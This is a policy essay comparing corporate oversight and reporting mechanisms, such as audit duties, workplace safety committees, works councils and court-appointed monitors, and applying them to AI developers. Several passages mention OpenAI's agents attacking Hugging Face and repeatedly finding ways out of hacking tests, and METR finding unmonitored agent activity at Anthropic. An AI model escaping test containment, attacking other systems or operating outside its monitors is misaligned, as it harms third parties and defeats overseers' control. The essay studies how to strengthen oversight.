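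An auditor can also avoid the duty to report by never concluding that the act is illegal, or that it is material, or that management has been too slow. She has a motive to do so, because the client pays her firm and may replace it. A severe penalty for hiding a finding could make this worse, since a timid auditor may feel safer making no finding at all.

The evidence from animal research points more to problems that committees never found. Inspectors who usually visited once a year discovered failures at nearly half of all facilities, and at 118 of them the committee had not done its own inspections properly. This may be due more to overwork than to cowardice, but the 15-day reporting period doesn't start in either case. Most companies avoid escalation even earlier by never creating a qualified legal compliance committee, which could report to the SEC.

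All three explanations probably hold for Section 10A, but the published numbers can't show how much each contributes. They don't include how many illegal acts auditors raised with boards and the boards then fixed. If auditors had raised 500 such acts and reported 29, the threat of a report would appear to be working very well, but if they had raised only 35, they would appear to be avoiding the question of whether acts were illegal. A rule for AI companies could easily prevent this gap by requiring each safety committee to tell the regulator once a year how many violations it found, how many deadlines management missed and how many issues it escalated.

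### Duties, clocks and penalties

| Who oversees | What triggers a report | Time limit | Who reports | Must they report? | Consequences of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal care committee | A significant deficiency remains after its deadline | 15 business days | The committee, through the Institutional Official | Yes | APHIS can cite or fine the facility; the rule sets no penalty for members |
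| Human-subjects review board | Serious or continuing noncompliance, an unexpected risk, or a suspended study | "Prompt" | The institution, under its written procedures | Yes | The government can suspend funding |
| Auditor under Section 10A | The auditor concludes that management has not remedied a material illegal act | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | The board, or the auditor if the board doesn't | Yes | The SEC can suspend or fine the auditor |
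| Qualified legal compliance committee | The company fails to carry out the committee's recommendation | None | The committee, by majority vote | No | None for choosing not to notify |

Reporting duties tend to be used more when they are mandatory. Auditors sent the SEC 29 reports in a little over seven years, whereas the SEC describes the cases in which a compliance committee might write to it as rare. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because every listed company has an auditor and few have such a committee. But that is partly because the committee is voluntary, and companies seldom choose to create a body that can report them.

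The legal duty alone did not get many auditors to report, though. They sent fewer than two reports a year until the end of 1999 and almost seven a year after that. In October 2000 the SEC filed its first actions against auditors who had failed to report. In five of the six cases settled by 2003, auditors agreed to suspensions of one to ten years from practicing before the SEC, which could end a career. Fear of suspension may have persuaded others to report. But auditors everywhere also became more careful after Enron collapsed in 2001, so the penalties can't explain the whole increase.

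This is the closest thing to a test of Braithwaite's belief that a few prosecutions would make compliance directors speak up, and it modestly supports him. It also suggests pairing the penalty for silence with a duty to look for violations, such as the animal care committee's duty to inspect every six months. Otherwise a safety committee at an AI company could avoid the penalty by never checking whether the monitoring software was running.

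The evidence on fixed deadlines is weaker, because nobody has published the number of reports made under the 15-day rule. But a fixed deadline makes it easier to prove that a required report is missing. A laboratory inspector can read the committee's correction plan, see that the date has passed and ask for the report. An SEC lawyer who suspects an auditor of failing to report must reconstruct what the auditor knew and when management's delay became unreasonable. At an AI company, the deadline in the committee's written finding could serve the same purpose as the date in the laboratory's correction plan, as long as management couldn't change it later.

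Leniency can also encourage companies to report misconduct. In 2016 the board of LendingClub, an online lender, learned of irregularities in $22 million of loan sales. It had the founder and chief executive resign, set up a committee of independent directors to investigate, and reported the executives' misconduct to the authorities. Armour and colleagues note that the company's prompt report was one reason the Justice Department and the SEC decided not to prosecute it. But LendingClub's directors had already turned against the chief executive. A board that still supports its management has less reason to report in exchange for leniency, and is also the most likely to ignore a committee's finding.

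## Workplace committees that can call an inspector or go to court

A board that supports its management can keep a committee's finding inside the company. Workplace law in some countries prevents this by letting representatives chosen by the workers take concerns outside it. In Ontario and British Columbia, these representatives can bring in a government inspector or regulator. A Swedish safety representative can ask the government for an order against the employer, and can stop dangerous work on their own authority. Dutch employees can challenge some major management decisions in court.

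### Ontario's joint committees

In Ontario, workers and managers look for hazards together on joint health and safety committees. The Government of Ontario's *Occupational Health and Safety Act* (1990) requires at least half of a committee's members to be workers without managerial duties. The workers' union selects these members, or the workers do if they have no union. The employer picks the other members from its managers, and each side chooses a co-chair.

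A worker member normally inspects the workplace every month. The committee can get information about hazards from the employer. If the employer tests equipment or materials for safety, a worker member can attend the start of the test to make sure the method is valid.

The committee can't order repairs, but the employer has to answer its written recommendations. If a furniture factory's committee recommends on 1 June that the company put a guard on a saw, the company must reply in writing by 22 June with either a timetable for installing it or its reasons for refusing. If the managers on the committee won't support the recommendation, the workers' co-chair can send it alone after trying in good faith to reach agreement, a power Ontario introduced in 2012. Without it, a committee split evenly between workers and managers could easily recommend nothing.

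The company can still refuse. The act's section on committees gives the committee no appeal, though an inspector can read its minutes. But if the saw is dangerous, the workers have stronger options.

### Refusing work and stopping it

A carpenter who has reason to believe that a saw is likely to endanger him or another worker can refuse to use it. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* describes two stages. In the first, the supervisor investigates immediately, with the carpenter and a workers' representative present. If the carpenter still has reasonable grounds to think the saw is unsafe, he can keep refusing, which starts the second stage. Someone from either side must then notify a government inspector, who decides in writing whether the saw is likely to endanger anyone. If it is, the inspector will typically order the company to fix it, and if it isn't, the carpenter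 has to go back to work.

While waiting for the inspector, the company may ask a second carpenter to use the saw. But a manager must first tell her about the refusal and the reason for it, in front of a workers' representative, and she can refuse too.

In Ontario, one worker's refusal doesn't shut down a machine. That usually requires two *certified members* to agree, one from each side of the committee. The Government of Ontario's *Part II Administration* explains that certified members have had specialized safety training. They can stop work only if something breaks the safety law, the breach endangers a worker, and any delay in dealing with it may seriously endanger a worker. If the two members disagree, either can ask an inspector to investigate. If they agree, the employer must stop the work immediately, and only those two members or an inspector can cancel the order.

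Requiring the management member's consent is a weakness. If it leaves workers at serious risk, a certified member or an inspector can go to the Ontario Labour Relations Board, a tribunal that can allow a certified member at that company to stop work without that consent for a set period. Some employers may also accept this arrangement voluntarily.

The tribunal also hears complaints that a certified member recklessly or in bad faith used, or failed to use, the power to stop work, and it can take away the member's certification. Under Braithwaite's plan, compliance directors could be punished only for staying silent. Ontario's rule also discourages members from stopping work to win an unrelated argument with management.

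### British Columbia's way out of a deadlock

British Columbia requires a joint committee in every workplace that regularly has 20 or more workers. Workers without a union elect their representatives by secret ballot. Employers have 21 days to answer a recommendation, as in Ontario, but in British Columbia either co-chair can report the employer to the Workers' Compensation Board, the province's workplace safety regulator, if it refuses the recommendation. A co-chair can also go to the Board if the committee can't agree. If an employer says it needs more than 21 days and the committee finds its explanation unreasonable, the Board can set a deadline.

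One person chosen by the workers can therefore go to the regulator without the majority vote that a qualified legal compliance committee needs. That person can raise any disagreement about workers' health or safety, not just violations, so the regulator can hear a dispute about how much risk is acceptable.

However, the law says only that the regulator "may investigate" and try to resolve the matter, so a co-chair can send the file but can't force the regulator to act on it. Also, when workers don't choose any representatives, the employer must find and assign them, so in a workplace where few people care about the committee, management may end up choosing the members for both sides.

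### Sweden's safety representatives

In Sweden, individual safety representatives, who usually come from the local union, can take a problem to the regulator. A representative who wants a problem fixed must first ask the employer under chapter 6, section 6a of *The Swedish Work Environment Act* (1977). The Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Examples of 6:6 a requests to the employer* provides sample letters. In one, the representative cites rules on ergonomics and workplace design, sets a reply date and warns that they will turn to the authority if the answer isn't satisfactory. The letter also has a line for a manager to sign on receipt, so the employer can't later claim it never arrived.

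If the employer still doesn't act, the representative can ask the Swedish Work Environment Authority to order the employer to fix the problem (an injunction) or to forbid the activity (a ban). The authority's *Request for action (6:6a)* includes a form for submitting the original letter, the employer's reply and a list of what remains undone. An official can use these to check quickly whether the employer had a fair chance to fix the problem. Appeals against the authority's decision go to the administrative courts.

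Most cases may never get that far. In *Request for action on working conditions and working hours*, the Swedish Work Environment Authority tells representatives that contacting the employer is "normally enough". Employers may be taking the threat of an order seriously, but this is general advice rather than a measurement, and many employers would presumably fix a broken chair without any threat.

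A representative can also stop work that seriously and immediately threatens someone's life or health. According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Suspension of work by safety representatives*, the person at risk can be an employee or a hired worker. The representative informs the employer, stops the work and waits for the authority's decision.

No manager has to agree to the stop. Unlike Ontario's certified members, the representative also doesn't need to find a breach of the law. This is useful in an emergency, when people can often see that something is dangerous before anyone has worked out which rule it breaks. It would be even more useful with a new technology, since the rules may not yet cover its most serious dangers. But a mistaken representative can stop legal and safe work until an official arrives.

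### Dutch works councils

In the Netherlands, companies with at least 50 employees must have a works council elected by the employees. Its rights extend well beyond safety. According to the legal publisher Sdu, management must consult the council on decisions that include selling part of the company, making major investments, introducing new technology and making changes that will affect the environment. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, says management must explain its reasons, the consequences for staff and what it will do about them.

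If management decides against the council's advice, it must generally wait a month before carrying out the decision. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialized part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's *When does the WC have the right to give its advice?* notes that the council can also appeal if new facts come to light that could have changed its advice. The court considers whether the decision was reasonable and can force the company to withdraw it.

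The month's delay is meant to stop management from closing a department before a judge can consider the case, but it is probably too short to do this alone. Jagodziński (2022), in a survey of employee rights for the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the court normally schedules a hearing six to eight weeks after receiving a petition. A council that fears the company will go ahead in the meantime has to ask the court for a temporary order.

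The court also leaves management a lot of freedom. De Clercq, another law firm, says the council's right gives it significant influence but no veto. Management can usually go against the council's advice if it has followed the consultation process carefully and justified its decision well.

A company that skips consultation is in a much weaker position. In May 2026 the court ruled against DecatNS, part of the sporting goods group Decathlon, for failing to consult its works council about reorganizing a design team. Bakker (2026) explains in *The Obligation to Consult the Works Council in International Restructurings* that the court considered this a major change, although DecatNS had called it a limited adjustment within an international group.

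Jagodziński reports that works councils withdraw 73 percent of the cases they file over their right to give advice, and the other 27 percent lead to a court decision. He uses these figures to illustrate the importance of settlements. Some councils probably withdraw because the company has offered a compromise, and others because they expect to lose.

The threat of an appeal may also be weakening. *Enterprise Chamber case law on the right of prior advice* (2025), by the law firm Houthoff, notes from the court's 2024 annual report that councils had been bringing fewer cases for several years and winning fewer of them. Companies may have become better at consulting their councils, but managers who see councils lose will also worry less about the next appeal.

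### The evidence on injuries and enforcement

The best-known study of Ontario's committees suggests that they reduced injuries only in some workplaces. *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees* (Lewchuk, Robb and Walters, 1996) used the provincial compensation board's records of lost-time accidents, which are injuries that keep someone off work, at individual firms from 1976 to 1989. The records begin before Ontario made the committees compulsory and continue for years afterwards.

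The committees significantly reduced the rate of lost-time accidents where managers and workers had some sympathy for managing safety together. Making committees compulsory appears to have had little effect where either side resisted, so requiring a committee may not be enough to restrain an unwilling employer.

Even the positive result may be partly due to selection, because managers who welcomed a committee may also have bought safer machines or trained workers better in the same years.

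Boden's study of 127 large manufacturers in Massachusetts also suggests that having a committee isn't enough. Firms with a committee did not have fewer health and safety complaints than firms without one. But among 13 firms where Boden interviewed committee members, those whose members rated the committee as effective had fewer inspections. In Britain, however, Reilly found 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees in manufacturing plants with joint committees than in plants without them. That is a large difference, but plants with committees may also have differed in other ways.

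Oregon provides better evidence on whether workers use an outside authority. The state made safety committees compulsory in 1991. *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes for or supplements to labor unions?* (Weil, 1999) compared workplace inspection records from the two years before and after. Enforcement became considerably stronger in unionized workplaces but rose only slightly in others, which widened the gap between them.

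The law gave similar committees to workplaces with and without unions. The State of Oregon's *2015 Oregon Revised Statutes* (2015) require equal numbers of employer and employee representatives. The employee representatives either volunteer or are elected by their peers, and the state can inspect the committee's records. But a volunteer in a workplace without a union may not know how to call an inspector, and has nobody to turn to if the manager takes offense. A union can provide that knowledge and support.

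Weil measured enforcement rather than injuries, but enforcement probably prevents injuries if it has consequences. According to *At Work*, the newsletter of Canada's Institute for Work & Health, a systematic review led by Emile Tompa found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty. The mere possibility of an inspection was less effective. Together with Weil's findings, this suggests that a committee can improve safety by bringing in an inspector who then penalizes the employer, though that is an inference from separate studies.

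The *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*, a University of British Columbia project that Yassi and colleagues published in 2013, drew on 31 studies to try to explain why some committees do better than others. It was a realist review, which looks for the conditions under which a measure works instead of calculating one average effect. Experts from government, employers and unions helped interpret the results. Important conditions included giving members adequate information and education, without which they would have little to tell an inspector about a hazard.

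*Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, a recent paper on Ontario, concludes from a review of earlier studies that committees are most effective when their worker members have union support, time for training and clear ways to escalate unresolved problems, including the power to trigger an inspection. It also notes that some committees exist only on paper, and that workers may not know who represents them.

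This evidence supports letting committees call an inspector or go to court, but it doesn't show how much that power contributes. Workplaces with strong unions are also likely to have better training and more confident representatives. To isolate the power's effect, researchers would need to compare similar committees with and without it, for instance by studying British Columbia's rule on rejected recommendations alongside Ontario's act.

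Unions may also matter more than committees do. For *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19* (2023), Moore, Cai and colleagues surveyed 648 union safety representatives in Britain and studied 12 organizations in detail. Only half reported having a safety committee. The researchers concluded that workers' ability to represent themselves independently of any formal structure was crucial to preventing risks during the pandemic. The survey covered only union representatives, so it can't show how workers without a union managed.

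### Staff at AI companies

AI developers' employees rarely belong to unions, which is probably the biggest obstacle to copying these systems. A law could still let them elect representatives by secret ballot, as British Columbia's does. But Oregon's experience suggests that these representatives would make little use of an inspector without outside support. Making the company pay for an adviser and a lawyer whom the representatives choose could help. Nobody has shown that this would replace what a union does, but it would give worried engineers someone to consult.

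The existing laws also protect too few people for this purpose. Ontario's stop-work power requires a danger to a worker. British Columbia's law aims to protect workers and "other persons present at workplaces", which excludes people an AI system harms over the internet. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the main danger was to another company. An OpenAI engineer with Ontario's right to refuse unsafe work would have had no obvious grounds to use it. A version of these laws for AI would have to cover danger to the public.

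Dutch law comes closer because it covers the introduction of new technology and doesn't require anyone to be in danger. A works council could plausibly claim a right to be consulted before its company gave staff a powerful new model. Releasing the model to customers is less clearly covered. Even if it were, management could probably go ahead over the council's objections after consulting it carefully.

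Employees' motives also differ, because a carpenter who stops an unguarded saw may be protecting himself, while an AI researcher who delays a model mostly protects strangers. If she owns shares in the company, the delay may also cost her money. OpenAI's employees revolted when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so representatives elected by such a workforce might well side with management.

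The individual right to refuse work may suit AI companies better than an elected committee, because a safety warning can be right even when most of the staff disagree with it. With a right to refuse, either of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have declined to run an unmonitored test and had an outside inspector decide whether it was safe. An elected committee might have gone along with a majority of staff who wanted the model released on time.

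Ontario's rule about the second worker would also be useful. Under it, if an engineer had refused to restart OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July because the agents kept finding ways out, her manager could have asked a colleague to do it, but only after explaining the refusal. The message board from June might have come up in that conversation, before the tests resumed.

The right to watch the start of a safety test would be even easier to adopt. A suitably trained staff representative could watch a test for dangerous abilities begin and check that it was the test the company had committed to in its safety framework. If the team had left out the hardest tasks, she could object before anyone relied on the results.

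All of these rights depend on an inspector who can decide quickly. Ontario's inspector can visit the factory and look at the saw, but an AI inspector might need days and access to confidential systems to judge whether a test is safe. If every stop lasted weeks, representatives would hesitate to order one, and companies would strongly oppose putting the power into law. Using Sweden's system of stopping first and waiting for the authority would therefore require, for AI, inspectors who already know the company's systems.

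## Outside monitors who work alongside internal committees

An independent monitor working inside a company before anything goes wrong would already know its systems if something did. American regulators and courts have often required companies to accept such monitors, usually after a serious violation.

The internal committee is responsible for fixing a problem, so it orders the repair and sets the deadline. The monitor checks whether the repair works and reports to both the company and an outside authority. In the earlier example of the untested model, the committee would order the research team to withdraw it from all 200 engineers. On the fifth day, the monitor would check the access records, find that 50 engineers still had the model, and report this to the regulator and the board. Management might still persuade the committee to wait another week, but it couldn't hide the delay from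 the regulator.

The monitor shouldn't design the repair, because it would then have to judge its own work. Having a monitor is also no reason for the committee to be less careful.

### What makes a monitor independent

A common compromise is for the company to propose a monitor whom the authority can reject. A company choosing alone could pick a lenient one, and an authority choosing alone might pick someone who doesn't understand the business.

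The company usually pays the monitor, which gives the monitor a reason to please it. This matters less if the company can't dismiss the monitor or hire it again later. The monitor may also hope for a job at the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper led by the research organization GovAI, notes that certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Monitors at AI companies could face the same wait, but few people have the expertise, and a long ban might deter many of them.

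A monitor who sees only the documents that managers select can review only the managers' account of events. Monitors need to be able to test systems, question staff in private and request more information when something looks odd. Even then, employees may move sensitive conversations where monitors can't see them.

The reporting line determines who learns about a problem. A monitor that reports directly to the authority is in a stronger position than one whose report passes through the company, especially if the company can edit it. Rules on removal also matter, because a monitor may avoid writing a critical report if the chief executive can dismiss the monitor afterward.

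A monitoring arrangement can end on a fixed date or when the company has shown that it has improved. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the company can wait for it without improving. An open-ended arrangement gives the company a reason to improve sooner, but over the years the monitor may grow too friendly with the people it watches. Rotating the monitor's staff helps, though each newcomer has to be taught how the company works.

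### Facebook's privacy committee and its assessor

The most elaborate American version of this structure applies to Facebook, now called Meta. In 2012 the company settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered it to set up a privacy program and have outsiders assess the program. In 2019 the government accused the company of breaking that order, partly by failing to maintain an adequate program. Outsiders were therefore already assessing the program during the years when, according to the government, it was inadequate.

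The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order, which took effect in April 2020 and lasts 20 years. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires a privacy committee made up entirely of independent directors. The committee must meet at least four times a year, and management must brief it each quarter on new privacy risks and on old ones that persist.

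The order also requires an outside assessor to examine the privacy program, first after six months and then every two years. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without management in the room. It must look for gaps in the program and explain its evidence, and it can't rely mainly on what managers say. Facebook must give the assessor all relevant material except what the company can reasonably claim is legally privileged. The FTC can require the assessor to hand over its own documents within ten days, and the assessor can't withhold them by claiming privilege or trade secrets.

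Much of the order is about who can remove whom:

- Facebook can remove the assessor only if a majority of the privacy committee agrees, and the removal needs FTC approval.
- The compliance officers who run the privacy program need the committee's approval, and only the committee can remove them.
- The board can remove a director from the committee only if a separate committee of independent directors recommends it.
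- Shareholders can remove the committee's members only with two-thirds of the votes, which is more than chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls, according to the FTC (2019).

These rules address the worry among Braithwaite's readers that management could get rid of an inconvenient compliance director. The assessor's position is weaker at the start because Facebook selects the assessor, subject to approval by the committee and the FTC.

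Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must also certify every quarter that the program complies with the order, and that they know of no material violation that the company has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. This resembles the quarterly declaration Braithwaite proposed in 1982, but adds the chief executive's signature. A false certification exposes the signer to personal civil and criminal penalties. But Zuckerberg may rely on his own knowledge, statements from staff and summaries of internal reviews, so he can honestly certify compliance even if there is a problem nobody has told him about.

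If an outside app or business obtains the data of 500 or more users in violation of Facebook's terms, Facebook must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming it. It must then send updates every 30 days until it has fixed the problem. The committee has no duty to write to the FTC when management ignores the committee. The order relies on the assessor, the certifications and the incident reports to get that information to the FTC.

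### What happened after the assessor found gaps

Facebook selected the consulting firm Protiviti as its assessor, and the government approved the choice. Protiviti's first report covered October 2020 to April 2021. Facebook said in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) that it had sent the report to the FTC, the Justice Department and its own privacy committee, and that the report recognized the company's high level of cooperation.

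Protiviti reported that the main foundations of a good program were in place, but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. The news service MLex obtained the assessment, and Swift (2021) described both the praise and the criticism in *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Protiviti was evidently willing to criticize Facebook in a report to its regulator, even though Facebook had selected it as the assessor.

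In May 2023 the FTC used the report against Meta. Its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* alleged that Meta had failed to establish an effective privacy program. It cited Protiviti's findings on matters including risk assessments and the handling of other companies' apps, the area that had led to the earlier case. The FTC blacked out most of the individual findings in the public version, and the visible text doesn't describe what the privacy committee did about the findings.

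The FTC also alleged that Meta had misled the public. The company had promised to stop sharing private data with apps that a user hadn't opened for 90 days, but some apps kept receiving it until June 2020. Coding errors had also let children using Messenger Kids talk to people their parents hadn't approved. Those errors ended in July 2019, before the new order took effect, so they aren't evidence against the new committee. Most of the data sharing with inactive apps also happened before then.

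The FTC proposed that Meta release no new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied fully and had no material gaps. Under this proposal, the assessor would be able to block releases as well as report problems. That would give Meta a powerful reason to fix the gaps, but also to pressure the assessor.

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) rejected the allegations, saying that the company's program was working well and that it would have spent more than $5 billion on it by the end of that year. American Action Forum, a policy group, objected that the FTC was relying on a 2021 report, the first in a series, when a newer one was probably about to appear. This complaint is reasonable, because a review of a program's first six months shows how it began, and the company had had two years to improve it.

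Meta sued in November 2023 to stop the FTC from changing the order. In a separate challenge, a lower court ruled that it had no power to review the proposed changes, but an appeals court told it to look again, Perlman (2025) reported in *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal*. In April 2026, the government was still defending its right to reopen the case, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) shows. According to the FTC's *Litigation Status Report* (2026), a judge paused Meta's 2023 lawsuit in June 2025, and the two sides filed a joint update a year later.

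The FTC received the information it needed within months, but it took nearly two years to act and then had to defend its powers. Almost five years after the assessor sent its report, the courts were still considering whether the FTC could respond as it wanted. Because AI systems change too quickly for such delays, an order that includes a monitor should also set out in advance what happens if the monitor finds a serious gap, so that the company can't argue about it for years.

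### Corporate integrity agreements in health care

American health care regulators have used the same structure many times. When the government accuses a hospital chain or drug company of defrauding a public program such as Medicare, the company usually settles. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services could exclude the company from all federal health programs, which would ruin many companies, but often agrees not to if it signs a *corporate integrity agreement*, typically for five years.

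The agreement usually requires a compliance officer and a compliance committee of senior managers. The compliance officer cannot be subordinate to the general counsel or the finance chief, who might prefer to keep a problem quiet. The company also hires an independent review organization, often an accounting or consulting firm, to check the company's work each year. In a billing case, the reviewers might compare a sample of claims with the patients' medical records.

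The company chooses and pays the reviewers, but the inspector general can reject them. If the company dismisses them, it has to explain why. Their reports normally reach the inspector general as part of the company's annual report, which is a weaker arrangement than reporting directly. Officials can order their own review if they doubt the reviewers' work.

The company must report some problems without waiting for the annual report. It generally has 30 days to tell the inspector general about a *reportable event*, such as a substantial overpayment or anything a reasonable person would consider a probable violation of health care law. It must report the event even if it has already fixed the problem. The 30 days start when the company determines that the event has occurred, so a slow investigation can delay the report, much as an auditor can delay under Section 10A by not reaching a conclusion.

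The agreement sets daily fines for missed duties, and a serious breach can still lead to exclusion. In 2014 the inspector general excluded CSHM, which managed a chain of children's dental clinics, for repeated breaches that included failing to report serious problems with the quality of care. Two years later Kindred Healthcare paid a penalty of more than $3 million, the largest under such an agreement at the time, for failing to correct improper billing in its hospice business. A committee at another health company could cite these cases if a manager asked what would happen if the company missed a deadline.

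But the agreements don't reliably change large companies. Pfizer signed one in 2004 after a case about illegally marketing a drug. In 2009 it signed a second and paid $2.3 billion over its marketing of several other drugs. Some of that marketing took place during the years the first agreement covered. It signed another in 2018 after a dispute about paying patients' share of drug costs. One explanation is that a giant drug company may doubt the government would exclude it, because that would deprive patients of its medicines. A clinic manager like CSHM is easier to replace. The same problem could arise with an AI developer whose models hospitals and government agencies use every day.

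These cases can't show how well the agreements work on average. Companies sign the agreements because they are in trouble, so comparing these companies with others would be misleading. Officials also hear about more violations at companies that must report them.

### Millstone's employees and the order to restart

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had a problem similar to the one at OpenAI, where employees warned executives and saw little change. George Galatis, an engineer, had objected to how the plant handled spent fuel. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors had shut down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to approve any restart. An NRC review group concluded that managers had been hostile to dissent for years.

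On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the plant's operator to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The operator also had to hire an independent organization, subject to NRC approval, to oversee the plan, and it chose Little Harbor Consultants. The plant kept its own employee concerns program and set up an employee panel to oversee it. The consultants interviewed workers, reviewed how the plant handled individual complaints, and reported to both the company and the NRC.

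The oversight would continue until the company's performance satisfied the NRC that it had corrected the problem, so the plant couldn't end it by waiting. Each month of delay also meant paying for a plant that produced no electricity. Managers had treated complaints as a nuisance, but they now needed employees to tell an outsider that they felt free to complain.

The NRC approved the restart of the third reactor in June 1998, after the consultants reported that conditions had improved enough. It ended the special oversight in 1999, the same year the second reactor restarted. The company permanently closed the first reactor.

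This is the most encouraging of the precedents, though it involves only one plant. The NRC was also checking the reactors' technical condition, and new managers had arrived, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the consultants. Employees might also have given better answers to save the plant and their jobs. But the case shows the value of making an overseer's findings count toward a decision the company badly wants. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a rule that it couldn't resume a suspended test or release until an outsider confirmed that the problem was fixed.

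### PG&E's probation monitor

A court can also appoint a monitor as part of a criminal sentence. In 2010 a gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. A jury convicted PG&E in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the investigation. In January 2017 a judge sentenced the company to five years of probation and required it to pay for a monitor.

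The monitor first focused on gas, but PG&E's power lines then started a series of deadly wildfires. In 2019 the judge, William Alsup, expanded the monitor's work to include unannounced inspections of power lines and nearby trees. He also made compliance with PG&E's own wildfire plan a condition of probation, and told a board committee to track the company's progress. This made the company's published plan enforceable by a judge, which most AI safety frameworks are not.

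The monitor gave Judge Alsup information he wouldn't otherwise have had, including evidence that tree crews had missed dangerous trees. But the fires continued. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. When the probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that the court had failed to rehabilitate the company, which he called "a continuing menace to California."

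Even a better monitor would not have overcome old equipment, dry forests and years of neglected maintenance, and no one knows how many fires there would have been without a monitor. Federal law's five-year limit on felony probation was a clearer weakness, because it ended the court's power over PG&E while the judge still thought the company was dangerous.

### METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI

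AI developers have also begun to let outsiders work inside their offices, though no regulator or court has ordered them to. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators can use a developer's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents much as an employee can. Outside testers have usually worked with a model through an external connection, so they learn little about how the developer uses it internally.

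METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR described one as very hard to notice without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Another had left some agent activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

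That is a good result for three weeks' work by one person, but it doesn't show what would have happened if a fix had been expensive. METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to act, and a follow-up visit was only a tentative plan.

The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to investigate how the agents had behaved. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so they could clear up questions and fill gaps in earlier drafts. They also asked for and got a fuller set of transcripts than OpenAI had first provided.

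The evaluators' access still had serious limits. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report, apart from an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. The evaluators explained these limits in their report, so readers could at least judge how much to rely on it.

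| Outsider | Who received the findings | When the work ended or ends | What the company stood to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's assessor | The FTC, the Justice Department and the privacy committee | After 20 years | Fines, or a stricter order |
| Health care review organization | The company, then the inspector general | Typically after five years | Daily fines, or exclusion from federal programs |
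| Millstone's consultants | The operator and the NRC | When the NRC was satisfied | Permission to restart |
| PG&E's monitor | The company, prosecutors and the court | After five years | Tougher probation conditions |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, then the public | After three weeks | Reputation |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, then the public | After six days | Reputation |

### The promises of September 2026

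In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Under his proposal, the company could redact sensitive security or commercial information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove findings for being unfavorable. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. OpenAI announced its first phase of assessments in November.

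These commitments go well beyond the two pilots, but a chief executive's promise leaves open most of the terms that determine independence. Charnock and colleagues recommend settling them in a contract before an assessment begins. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer should grant the evaluators' requests for further information unless it gives them a specific reason for refusing. The contract should also protect evaluators from legal action over tests within the agreed scope.

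The paper recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any deletions affected their conclusions. The developer would publish a response stating which recommendations it would adopt and when. For payment, the paper cites minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, which rule out significant commercial ties to the developer and fees that depend on the findings.

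Outside evaluators with continuous access at OpenAI might have connected the early warnings that its staff missed, and checked the repairs before the tests resumed in July. But few organizations can do this work, and evaluators based permanently at one developer cannot test models elsewhere.

One option in the paper is an exit clause that would let the developer stop publication after seeing the findings, although the public would still learn that an assessment had taken place. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would undermine the arrangement if a developer insisted on it, because the worst findings would be the least likely to be published. Charnock and colleagues say that developers should guarantee not to block publication.

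### Where evaluators can take a serious finding

The same paper considers what evaluators should do when a developer doesn't act on their findings. When there is no formal procedure, as in METR's review at Anthropic, evaluators tell the developer and hope it acts. This demands little of the company, so voluntary assessments are easier to arrange, but the findings may never reach anyone senior.

The paper's first tier of escalation is a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person would have to review the findings and oversee the response, so that a finding doesn't get lost within the team that caused the problem. But the employee may want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive fix.

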